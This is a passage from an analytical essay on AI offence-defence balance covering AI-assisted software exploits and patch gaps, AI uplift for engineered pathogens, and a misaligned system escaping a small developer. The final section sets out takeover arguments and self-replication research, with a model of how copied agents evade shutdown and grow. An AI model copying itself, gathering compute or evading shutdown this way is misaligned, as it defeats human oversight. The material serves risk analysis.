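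Whittaker attributes the absence of a mass attack partly to the early distribution of fixes to large hosts, but also thinks people were lucky because the flaws were hard to exploit. Adrian Sanabria, a security analyst, found that the publicly available exploits did not seem to work. The security firm Trail of Bits had built one that its chief executive called production-grade, but kept it private. By then, PHP's fixes had been public for several days, and much of the security industry was using AI to work on them. This suggests that not every attacker can turn a published fix into a reliable exploit, even though GLM-5.3 did so for six versions of Firefox.

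A server that never gets the fix is protected only while the exploit is hard to build. If open-weight models keep trailing the frontier by six or seven months, an exploit that only the best specialists and models can build in October may be within anyone's reach by the following summer, and the server will still be vulnerable to it.

The repair was also incomplete. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) describes another flaw that became public two days after the October release and had no fix until November. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the November updates fixed seven critical flaws, one of which resulted from an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell. Administrators who had updated on the first day had to update again four weeks later.

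In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asked in December whether the security industry had faced a real emergency or had overreacted. The small number of known victims can't settle this, because the alarm itself may have prevented attacks. Sanabria hoped that the publicity had got administrators the support they needed to install critical updates.

### Organisations that install fixes late or never

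Arghire and Whittaker both note that many servers still ran outdated versions of PHP after the release. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, a 2025 paper by Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone, calls the owners of such machines "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software, employ too few security staff and struggle to install updates quickly. Such organizations are common. The paper cites a UK government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release, and only 19 per cent had given any staff security training in the past year.

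Neglecting updates can be a reasonable business decision. Updates cost money and sometimes break things, and a firm that nobody attacks sees no benefit from them. When criminals steal customers' data, the customers bear much of the loss, and the firm is rarely liable for it. Firms tend to increase security spending sharply only after an attack.

The paper argues that many vulnerable companies have escaped attack because they far outnumber the people skilled enough to break into them. If a break-in takes $20,000 worth of skilled labour and a criminal expects to make $5,000 from a small firm, the firm is safe even though its security is poor. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the attack becomes profitable. These numbers are invented, but the Firefox experiment suggests how costs could fall that far. A single $1,000 exploit works against everyone still using the same vulnerable version of the browser,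 so if 1,000 people haven't updated, it costs $1 per target, plus the expense of reaching them.

This calculation doesn't depend on how capable frontier models are. The attacker's cost falls because its own model has improved, while the firm's defences stay the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result that growing investment eventually favours the defence applies when the defender's investment grows too. A firm that doesn't respond to stronger attackers loses to them more often.

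Some small firms benefit from the best defenders' security teams, for example by hosting their data with Google or giving their staff Apple devices. But many firms also run custom software, or older products that they have modified, and no outside team is searching that code for flaws. Even for standard products, the supplier can publish a fix but cannot make customers install it.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* also warns against aiming for the standard that today's best-run companies meet, because attackers will build exploits sooner than they do now. Most British businesses have no policy of installing updates within two weeks, and even that would already be too slow against an attacker who needs two days. The paper predicts a dramatic rise in attacks on these organisations. There was no such rise in the first week of PHP2Shell, but the gradual rise that Saxe expects would be easy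 to miss.

### Faster fixes and wider coverage

Software companies have begun to respond. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. Ament and colleagues also recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and not publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. These measures shorten the time before a fix is available, but they do much less for people who are slow to install it.

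Suppose fixes enter the public code at random times between releases, and an attacker needs two days to turn a fix into an exploit. The table gives the average number of days that the attacker has a working exploit while the user is unprotected.

| Developer's practice | User updates at once | User updates two weeks late |
|---|---|---|
| Public fixes, release every four weeks | 12.1 days | 26 days |
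| Public fixes, release every week | 1.8 days | 15.5 days |
| Fixes private until release | 0 days | 12 days |

Changing from four-weekly to weekly releases removes 85 per cent of the exposure for prompt users and 40 per cent for late ones. Users who never update stay exposed in every row. An attacker who needs only 12 hours, as in the fastest Firefox attempt, would have an average of 3 days to attack prompt users of a browser with weekly releases.

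Keeping a fix private helps only until the release, because the update contains the fix. Anthropic's Windows test showed that Mythos Preview could work from a finished program without the source code. Ament and colleagues have not tested whether open-weight models can do this, but they expect the threat to grow. Secrecy is also harder for open-source projects, because outsiders must be able to inspect and build the code. Cornelißen mentions a security fix, proposed by a maintainer of the programming language OCaml, that somebody scanned ten minutes after it appeared.

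PHP's private distribution of the fix to large hosts did more than the table allows for. It protected many websites before the fix was public, which extended coverage as well as shortening the delay. But each additional recipient could leak the fix. If 50 companies each had a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40 per cent. Small hosts are therefore likely to remain outside such arrangements and to get the fix on the same day as attackers.

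Automatic installation improves coverage the most because it moves people from the right-hand column to the left. It is harder to introduce in companies whose old software might stop working after an update, and these are often the companies that fall behind. Lohn favours using AI to test updates, which could help these companies. Writing fixes faster would shorten only the earlier delay, and might not have done even that for PHP, whose developers could not agree on which of several possible repairs to use.

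Developers can avoid the patch gap for flaws they catch before release. Google used AI to find a bug in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the developers fixed it before any user received that version. The relative measure fits this case best, since a stronger model finds more flaws and the fixes reveal nothing that attackers can use. But catching flaws before release protects only new code, and the PHP flaws had been in released code for more than a decade.

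Defenders can also use the cheap models that worry them. Lambert thinks open-weight models provide balance between offence and defence. The Next Web reports that Cisco has released Antares, a set of open-weight models that search code for flaws. Such models could check software written for a single company, which no frontier laboratory is likely to examine. A small firm could in principle spend the same $1,000 checking its own systems that an attacker spends breaking into them.

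Someone would still have to run the model, judge the results and make the repairs, and trailing-edge organisations are short of such people. Each firm also has to do its own checking, even though one attacker can use the same exploit on thousands of firms. A supplier that offered this work as a managed service could spread the cost across many firms, and would probably help more of them than a free download would.

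Some devices get updates late or not at all. Cornelißen reports that the Epoch AI researchers are especially worried about routers and phones, where updates often take weeks or months. Sanabria notes that PHP also runs in twelve-year-old home routers, storage devices and the control pages of office equipment, and that many of these products no longer have a supplier who fixes them. He considers them low risk as long as untrusted networks can't reach them. Owners who remember they have such devices can therefore protect them by disconnecting them from the internet.

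## Engineered pathogens, where a stronger model may not supply a defence

A company that finds a flaw in its software can fix it and send users the repaired version, even if many of them install it late. If a laboratory's AI works out that a new pathogen would be dangerous, people still need a vaccine or a drug, which has to be tested, manufactured and given to each person individually. Meanwhile, a contagious pathogen spreads without further effort from the attacker.

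Engineered pathogens are probably the strongest case for the absolute measure. The argument from relative capability depends on defenders with a better model being able to fix the vulnerabilities that attackers would exploit with a weaker one. In biology, defenders may find a vulnerability years before they can fix it.

### The argument that biology favours attack

Pilz and colleagues argue that in fields that greatly favour attackers, the spread of models could pose an unacceptable risk even while the leading developers keep their lead. They think biotechnology may be one of these fields.

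Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to timing. Cures are complicated and slow to develop, and a pathogen copies itself, so a small release can become a worldwide outbreak before anyone has a countermeasure. They point out that many viruses still have no cure. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) adds that attackers would keep their advantage even if both sides had very capable AI, because defence takes deeper and broader knowledge. It takes deeper knowledge because repairing a living thing is harder than breaking it and a medicine has to be safe, and broader knowledge because an attacker can pick one pathogen while defenders have to be ready for all of them.

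If this is right, biology may be a field in which the attacker's task has a practical ceiling and the defender's task does not.

In the International AI Safety Report 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) are more cautious. They call the balance between offensive and defensive AI uncertain, and say that in biosecurity one study suggests attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it. The study is a 2025 paper by Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary from October 2025, lists the five differences between attack and defence that the RAND researchers describe. Four of them favour attackers:

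- Pathogens spread faster than people can develop and distribute vaccines.
- Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines and stockpiles cost billions.
- Attackers choose the threat, the time and the place.
- Attackers can fail repeatedly and try again, while one failure of defence could be catastrophic.

The fifth favours defenders, who have more money, better facilities and open access to science.

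The RAND paper is not mainly about AI, and it discusses kinds of advantage without measuring them. A count of four to one is weak evidence of which side would win, since one large advantage can outweigh several small ones. The point about cost is weaker than it looks, because governments can afford to spend billions to prevent a pandemic. The point about failure also overstates the attacker's position, since a failed attacker may end up in prison and defenders who miss a release can still contain the outbreak. The point about speed is harder to answer, because money spent after an outbreak begins can't recover the weeks already lost.

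The relative measure relies on the defenders' advantage in resources, which according to the summary could shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper and AI more helpful. The claim that attackers are ahead is therefore plausible, but the Safety Report supports it with only one qualitative study.

### Specialized models that need little compute

The worked example of ability X assumed that a dangerous ability first appears in a very expensive general-purpose model. Some biological abilities don't fit this assumption. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about 10^20 operations to train. At the rate given earlier, about 6 × 10^23 operations for $1 million, that would cost less than $200 today. The whole project would cost much more, because developers also pay for staff, data and failed experiments. AlphaFold is a scientific tool, not a weapon, but it shows that a specialized model with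 a dangerous use could fall far below a threshold based on training compute.

Other biological models are much larger. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that Evo 2, a model of DNA, was trained on about nine trillion DNA letters. It also describes a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. The survey examined 57 leading tools closely. Bengio and colleagues report that 23 per cent of these (about 13 tools) had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5 per cent of that group (8 tools) were fully open source. The survey found no sign that developers kept the riskier tools less accessible. In a different survey of 375 biological tools, only 3 per cent had any safeguards.

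Specialized tools are a problem for the relative measure because defenders may have no lead over small developers. If the best tool for some task is free to download, a small developer has the same one as the defenders. Frontier laboratories could still have better general-purpose models, but those help only if the laboratories can use them to protect against what the specialized tool makes possible.

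So far, the tools fall well short of what people fear most. Their designs often fail, so someone has to test them in a laboratory to find the ones that work. Researchers have used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria, but Chan and colleagues know of no published study that used AI to design a new human pathogen from start to finish and then tested it.

### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

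Developers can make a model less dangerous by withholding the data from which it would learn a harmful ability. This directly reduces danger by the absolute measure, because the model can do less, regardless of what other models exist. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) reports that ESM3, a protein model, did noticeably worse on virus-related tests because its developers had excluded viral proteins from its training data. The developers of Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect humans.

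Other people can train an open-weight model on the kind of data its developer excluded. Researchers who did this with Evo 2 improved its predictions about human viruses it had not seen, although Chan and colleagues describe one ability it gained as modest. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) also found that filtering may not stop a determined user from recovering harmful abilities. Retraining a model generally takes far less compute than building it, so a small developer with the right data and skills could do it.

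The evidence on general language models is mixed. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data was ten times as effective against harmful retraining as adding safeguards afterwards, though filtering may also remove useful abilities. OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss, an open-weight model it published in August 2025. It had reduced the share of biology in the training data, but *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), a paper by its researchers, concluded that this brought no easy gains.

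Filtering might work better if the removed data were hard to get. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes sorting new biological data by risk and controlling access to the small part that could give models dangerous abilities. A RAND team has a similar idea, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). The team is more worried about open data and tools than about drug companies' private ones, and suggests tiers of access so that legitimate scientists could still use the most sensitive collections. Access controls would slow some research, and they can't do much about data that thousands of people have already copied.

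### Whether AI helps novices

A general-purpose model could be dangerous if it taught an untrained person to do what used to take a specialist. Researchers have tested this with written questions, computer tasks and laboratory work, and have found that models help less as the work becomes more physical.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of specialized questions about solving laboratory problems, the best model in the original study scored 43.8 per cent, while virologists answering questions in their own areas averaged 22.1 per cent. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) put frontier models at around 52 per cent by July 2026, and reported that Claude Mythos outperformed three-quarters of the human participants in a test of biological design. Anthropic treated that result as an early warning, not as proof that the model had reached the company's next danger threshold.

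*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people using AI, because a model's high score on expert questions doesn't show that a novice would know what to ask it. Fifty-seven people with little or no biological experience attempted difficult problems from eight sets of tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. But the models often did better alone than with a novice in charge, so novices might gain more as they learn to use AI or leave more of the work to it. Most participants (89.6 per cent) reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

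The largest laboratory trial had a very different result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 novices into two groups for eight weeks of practical work on five tasks, which stood in for the skills needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. Both groups had the internet, and one also had leading AI models with the filters against dangerous requests switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

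AI seemed to help people get part of the way. The AI group succeeded more often in four of the five tasks and got further in almost every stage the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups found YouTube more useful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone do laboratory work teaches more than reading about it.

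So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed an important effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit from these models, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

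Other trials are smaller or older. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) collects several of them, and Chan and colleagues describe one that OpenAI ran with GPT-4. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the newest, in which the AI company Reflection compared its model Beam with the Chinese model Kimi K3 before release.

| Trial | Participants | Models | Work | Result |
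|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 100 | GPT-4 | Written answers | At most a mild benefit, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Claude 3 | Mixed weapons topics | No significant benefit |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | Claude | Laboratory | No evidence of benefit |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Small group | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Planning | Scores 2.53 and 1.70 times as high |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | Written and computer tasks | 4.16 times as accurate |
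| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3; GPT-5 for the last two weeks | Laboratory | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
| Reflection, 2026 | Small group | Beam, Kimi K3 | Planning | Not statistically significant |

Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. A small trial with one extreme result cannot establish that, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The company says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

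The large trials used models from the middle of 2025. Since then, Anthropic has released Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI its GPT-6 models and Google Gemini 4, so the results may understate how much the best models can now help a novice. They are more informative about models that anyone can download. When OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology, it did about as well on SecureBio's tests as o3, one of the models in Hong and colleagues' trial. Small developers could therefore get a model of roughly that generation in the month the trial ended, and they can now download much stronger ones.

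Some people also think the importance of practical skill is exaggerated, and Chan and colleagues cite an analysis which argues that the laboratory trials therefore understate the risk. Hong and colleagues' results give this view a little support. In one task that people had expected to be hard without a mentor, more than half of the participants with only the internet succeeded. However, the trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory, and success would have been harder if participants had also had to obtain materials or combine the steps into a single project.

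Even a modest benefit to attackers could matter, because a single successful attack might be catastrophic. Suppose that a thousand people will attempt such an attack over a decade, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 per cent. If AI makes each attempt 2.6 times as likely to succeed, that chance rises to about 2.6 per cent, and it would rise further if AI also persuaded more people to try. These numbers are invented, but a change of that size would not show up in any record of attacks until one had succeeded.

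### Skill, materials and screening

The most common reply to the argument from absolute capability is that information was never the main obstacle. An attacker also needs equipment, materials, practical skill and enough time without being noticed. The laboratory trials support this reply for novices working alone, but the reply is less reassuring about organized groups, which can combine several people's skills, or insiders, who may already have a laboratory. Chan and colleagues make both distinctions, and add that a small improvement could matter a great deal to a well-equipped state.

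This reply doesn't support the relative measure. Its claim that today's models are not sufficient for great harm would be just as true if the defenders had no AI. The claim could also become false without any change in the defenders' lead, for example if laboratory robots and commercial services took over more of the physical work.

Companies that make synthetic DNA can check customers' identities and screen their orders for dangerous sequences. Screening for a known hazard works equally well whether the customer had help from a strong model or a weak one, so this defence is partly independent of who leads at the frontier. But many screening systems look for similarity to known hazards, and Chan and colleagues warn that they may not recognize AI designs that differ from those. Companies would then need software that predicts what a sequence does. Defenders with better biological models would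 have an advantage in building it, which is a good argument for the relative measure. But the software protects people only if the companies that sell DNA use it.

### Defences that work against many pathogens

Some defences don't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance. Cleaner indoor air, protective equipment, stockpiles of medical supplies and early detection of outbreaks would all help against a natural pandemic too. Bengio and colleagues discuss most of these and think improving biosecurity directly can probably at least partly reduce biological risks, whether or not AI contributes to them.

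Several such measures together can stop an outbreak that one alone could not. If each infected person would infect three others, an outbreak shrinks once the measures prevent more than two-thirds of those infections. One measure that prevents a third of them isn't enough, but three independent measures of that strength leave only about 30 per cent, so each case leads to 0.9 new ones and the outbreak slowly dies out. None of these measures requires a better model than the attacker's. If each person would infect eight others, however, the same three measures leave 2.4 new infections per case, and the outbreak keeps growing, though more slowly. An attacker capable of making a pathogen that contagious might therefore overcome a defence that works well against ordinary diseases.

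These measures are a form of the adaptation that Toner and others have proposed, and they make a small developer's system less dangerous even if its distance from the frontier stays the same. However, they are expensive to introduce everywhere, and people have to install much of the equipment before an outbreak. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence about how well such measures would work against AI-related threats.

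AI can improve some defences against engineered pathogens. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind suggests using it to detect pandemics early, for instance by searching public reports or looking for genetic fragments that are rapidly becoming more common in wastewater. If infections double every week, finding an outbreak two weeks earlier means the response begins when a quarter as many people are infected. An adequate detection system would provide this benefit even if the attacker had an equally good model.

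More defence may not always make people safer. The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* imagines a state that has biological weapons but does not use them because the disease would spread back to its own people. If its neighbour built barriers that kept the disease from returning, the state would have less reason to hold back. This is a real concern in conflicts between states. It applies much less to a lone attacker, for whom the essay accepts that the rest of society can be treated as the defender, and it is not an objection to filters and vaccines that protect everyone.

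### Faster vaccines and drugs

The best argument for the relative measure in biology is that frontier models could speed up countermeasures. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins through reasoning and code, which people usually do with specialized biological models. Laboratory tests found evidence that designs bound to each of five targets, though specialized models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. UA.News reported that about 11 per cent of the designs bound. At that rate, a laboratory that tests 20 designs has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that binds, if each design's success is independent of the others.

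Binding to a target is an early step towards a drug. The drug still has to be safe, work in patients and reach them in time. Suppose 100 people are infected when work on a countermeasure begins, and that design takes 60 days, trials take 120, and production and distribution take 180. The table shows how many people would be infected when the countermeasure arrives, for different rates of outbreak growth.

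| Effect of AI | Days until arrival | Infections double every week | Infections double every three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | Most of the world | 14 million |
| Design ten times faster | 306 | Most of the world | 2.4 million |
| Design ten times faster, other steps twice as fast | 156 | 510 million | 17,000 |

These numbers are invented, and real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or avoid one another. But the example shows why a breakthrough in design may achieve little by itself. It arrives too late to matter in the fast outbreak, while in the slow one the same 54 days prevent about 12 million infections. Better AI therefore helps much more when clean air, protective equipment and early detection have already slowed the spread. It would help even more if it shortened trials and production, but those depend on regulators, factories and the time it takes to see how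 patients respond.

The calculation does not depend on the attacker's model. Defenders using the same model as the attacker would still save 54 days, and a large lead would not help if their AI were still too slow. A lead matters indirectly, because a weaker model may help an attacker make only a less contagious pathogen. But whether AI can provide a cure in time depends mostly on how good the defenders' AI is at this difficult task and how quickly people can act on its results.

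A head start is also harder to use in biology than in software. Many of the Glasswing partners could repair code in their 20 weeks. In the example, the trials alone take 17 weeks, and they can't begin until somebody knows what to protect against. The Course Correct notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agrees that biology favours attackers but finds it "conceivable" that technology could change this. The most promising way may be to develop drugs and vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. Companies could test those before an attack, while the strongest models are still in the hands of people who want to prevent one.

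## A misaligned system built by a small developer among stronger systems

In the cases so far, somebody has deliberately used AI to break into computers or design a pathogen. A small developer could also cause harm unintentionally. Suppose a firm trains an agent, or modifies an open-weight model, and the result is misaligned. It copies itself to computers outside the firm's control and keeps running there, while the leading laboratories run stronger systems in far greater numbers. By the absolute measure, the danger depends on whether the escaped system can take power or kill very many people by itself, and by the relative measure, it depends on whether the stronger systems can stop it.

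### Yudkowsky's argument that a careful leader only gains time

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to kill everyone. AGI here means AI that can think about any subject at least as well as people can. Most of the list concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the aims its developers intend. A few points concern other developers, and together they make an argument that applies directly to small ones:

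1. An AI with enough ability, and some means of affecting the outside world, can gain overwhelming power.
2. If such an AI is misaligned, people do not get a second try.
3. About two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world with AI, five others are able to, and weaker developers follow.
4. No AI that is weak enough to be safe whatever its aims is strong enough to stop them.
5. So a careful leader must use a strong, aligned AI to stop the others. Otherwise its care only delays the disaster.

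The third premise is the access effect applied to a catastrophic ability. The first premise makes the argument about absolute capability, because it sets a level of ability that is enough for takeover regardless of what other systems exist.

Yudkowsky supports the first premise by appealing to what he thinks physics allows. In his usual example, an AI gets people to assemble the beginnings of a microscopic factory without knowing what they are making. The example includes no other AI, but aligned systems of similar ability might screen the orders for the parts or notice the people involved. He could reply that the attack would be over before anyone noticed, and his 2008 paper argued that attackers generally have the advantage. The premise therefore depends on a claim about the offence-defence balance at very high levels of ability, which nobody has observed.

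In his argument, a lead is also useful because it gives time for prevention, though he expects it to be of little use once a dangerous system is running elsewhere. While few developers have AGI, he thinks they must carry out a "pivotal act", one large action that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is destroying all the specialized chips that AI runs on. He does not recommend this, but uses it to show roughly how powerful an AI the task would need.

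The two-year figure is an estimate. It applies to a developer with 1/36 of the leader's budget, if efficiency improves sixfold each year as assumed earlier. A developer with less money would need longer, unless it could get the leader's weights.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) describes what would have to be true for people to compete successfully with an unaligned AI. The assumption is that whatever the AI might do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could do something comparable and gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, so that people can decide later how to use it.

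The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move is never a disadvantage. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that same strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy.

To apply the idea to AI, suppose an unaligned system controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people with aligned AI control the other 99 per cent. We can divide these people into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the unaligned system. If each group can gain influence as effectively as that system, the system should end up with about 1 per cent of the influence. A system that escaped from a small developer would start with far less than 1 per cent of the resources. Even if it were very capable, it would remain a minor force,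 because people could use the same methods on a much larger scale.

The conclusion changes if the escaped system's resources grow faster than everyone else's. If it starts with a thousandth of the defenders' resources and doubles its resources relative to theirs every month, it catches up in ten months. If its relative resources grow by 10 per cent a month, it takes about six years, which gives people much longer to notice it and respond.

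Christiano acknowledges several ways the assumption can fail. People who care less than an unaligned AI about the distant future will put less effort into influencing that future, though he thinks this gives the AI only a one-time advantage. People might also hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. He thinks this could happen even if researchers understood alignment, because many people might not be trying to solve it.

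A "corrigible" AI respects its user's wishes, including the wish to correct it. In the discussion below the essay, Wei Dai objected that such an AI may also defer to the user's mistakes, while an unaligned competitor plans without them and exploits them. Christiano answered that he had in mind broad instructions, such as gaining influence that the user can direct later, rather than detailed business plans. Broad instructions would remove some of the handicap, but people would then be trusting the AI with much more and would depend more on its alignment.

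Surprise is another difficulty. If an escaped system's best strategy is a single attack that nobody can block, people cannot use the same strategy against the system unless they know that it exists and where it is.

The argument also assumes that one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose that people and an escaped system each have the same weapon, which has a 50% chance of giving its user control and otherwise destroys everyone. People value keeping control at 10, living under the system's control at 6 and destruction at 0. The system values control at 10 and everything else at about 0. If people use the weapon first, their expected value is 5. If they wait, the system uses it, and their expected value is 3. Surrendering gives them 6, so they surrender to an opponent that is no better armed than they are. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how an AI with little to lose can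 gain from threats that people would not want to make. In this example, a lead in capability protects people only if it lets them block the weapon.

### Containing less cautious developers

Holden Karnofsky's *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI could be dangerous without being more intelligent than people. AIs of roughly human ability might come to outnumber people and control more resources, which would give them the advantage if they coordinated against us. On this argument, takeover depends partly on relative numbers and resources. A small developer can run relatively few copies of its system, so the system would first have to acquire computing power on the scale the leading laboratories already have.

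Karnofsky has also asked what a cautious developer should do when less cautious ones are close behind. He compares this to a race through a minefield in which one mine can kill all the racers. A developer may set off a mine itself by moving too quickly, but if it moves too slowly, it leaves the outcome to somebody more careless. He hopes that cautious developers and governments will together always have enough power to contain the incautious ones, either by preventing them from deploying misaligned systems or by preventing those systems from causing a catastrophe.

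He suggests several ways to do this. Cautious developers can work on alignment, demonstrate dangers to others, make agreements that slow the race, and keep dangerous information and model weights secure. Governments can look for dangerous projects and stop them. Once developers are confident that a strong system is safe, they can use it to help with all these tasks. They can also deploy it widely, so that it finds and repairs security flaws before misaligned systems can exploit them, and competes with those systems for money and allies.

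Only the last step relies purely on the relative measure. The others reduce the number of misaligned systems or delay their arrival. Karnofsky has good reason to want these too, because some developers might not make the extra effort to build an aligned system, even if it takes only about 10 per cent more than building a misaligned one. If twenty developers can build a dangerous system and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of doing the extra work, the chance that at least one does not is 88 per cent.

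Yudkowsky and Karnofsky agree that a cautious leading developer cannot ignore the others. Yudkowsky thinks only drastic action would be enough, while Karnofsky thinks many less dramatic measures might add up. Much of this difference comes from the first premise of Yudkowsky's argument, that a single running system of sufficient ability is fatal. If that is true, containment after deployment is useless and prevention has to be perfect.

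### What an escaped system needs

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "rogue replication" for a failure in which agents copy themselves, acquire computing power and evade shutdown, until they form a population that sustains itself without anyone's permission. Rogue replication falls far short of taking over the world, but an escaped system would probably have to achieve it first.

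To make a working copy of itself, an agent needs its model's weights, the software that runs the model and a suitable computer. A frontier model's weights are behind a laboratory's security, but an agent built on an open-weight model can download its own. Getting the weights is therefore easier for a small developer's system than for a laboratory's.

According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), AISI's measure of self-replication ability rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. In the paper's own experiment, Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, copied itself across four virtual machines on three continents, using a different security flaw each time. AISI has seen no model attempt this spontaneously, and the paper suggests that current systems may lack any lasting motive to replicate.

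The copies then need somewhere to run. At the $16 an hour assumed earlier, a server for GLM-5.3 costs about $11,500 a month. An agent might earn the money, steal it, or avoid the cost by running on other people's computers. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) points out that criminals already take over computers to mine cryptocurrency, and that agents could also use stolen credentials to run copies at someone else's expense.

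Aligned systems can do the same work better or more cheaply, making it harder for a misaligned system to earn money honestly. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* notes that the misaligned system could still steal, because law-abiding systems cannot compete for stolen money. It adds that a takeover might need little money.

A stronger system may be harder to hide after it escapes. Qwen3.6-27B is less than a tenth the size of GLM-5.3, so many more machines can run it. Computers suitable for large models are expensive, and their owners have reason to notice if someone else is using them. This helps defenders, but it will help less as small models improve.

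A population of agents that has spread is also hard to shut down because, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* observes, nobody has authority over all the organisations whose computers the agents might use. Each owner can remove the copies it finds, but the others remain. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) tested a similar case in an isolated virtual network, using an AI-driven worm whose model ran on a single graphics chip. Individual agents often failed, but the worm had no central point that defenders could remove, and surviving copies kept returning to difficult targets until an attack succeeded.

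Whether such a population grows depends on whether it adds agents faster than it loses them. In the simplest version of Crawley and Tanaka's model, the agents work separately, and the expected change over one round of attempts is

N × (κq − μ)

A population of N active agents grows if q is greater than μ/κ, where q is the chance that one agent's attempt succeeds, κ is the average number of agents that a success adds, and μ is the share of agents lost during the round. For example, if each success adds two agents and defenders remove 30 per cent of agents every round, more than 15 per cent of attempts have to succeed for the population to grow. If defenders remove 60 per cent, more than 30 per cent have to succeed.

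The result is different if agents share discoveries. Crawley and Tanaka assume that a group's chance of success rises with its size, so there can be a critical number of agents below which a population shrinks and above which it grows. If a group of N₀ agents succeeds with probability p₀, the critical number is

N₀ × ((1 − p₀) / (1 − μ/κ))^(1/β)

where β measures how much larger groups gain from working together. In their example, 16 agents succeed 10 per cent of the time, growth requires 20 per cent, and β is 0.035. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see no growth, but a population of more than 463 would expand. The table extends the example to other values.

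| Success rate needed for growth | Critical number if 16 agents succeed 10% of the time | Critical number if 16 agents succeed 15% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 82 | 16 |
| 20% | 463 | 90 |
| 30% | 21,000 | 4,100 |

Raising the agents' success rate from 10 to 15 per cent makes the critical number about five times smaller. If defenders remove agents one and a half times as fast, the success rate needed for growth rises from 20 to 30 per cent and the critical number becomes about 45 times larger. If defenders remove agents at least as fast as agents that always succeeded could add them, the population won't grow, however skilled the agents are at breaking in. Growth in this model therefore depends on both the escaped system's ability and what defenders do, but the absolute measure leaves out the defenders.

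These values are illustrative, and Crawley and Tanaka do not claim to know whether today's agents are near such a threshold. Their model also makes two assumptions that favour the agents: large populations are no easier to detect than small ones, and computers to run on never become scarce.

A small developer is less likely than a leading laboratory to start with a population above the threshold. OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous mathematical problem, but its published results on hacking-related tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents. Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend that laboratories increase the number of agents gradually, in controlled conditions, and measure how the agents' abilities change.

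A population that survived without growing could still become more dangerous later by switching to better open-weight models as companies publish them. But a newly downloaded model might not share the old one's aims, so the escaped system would face the problem of aligning it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

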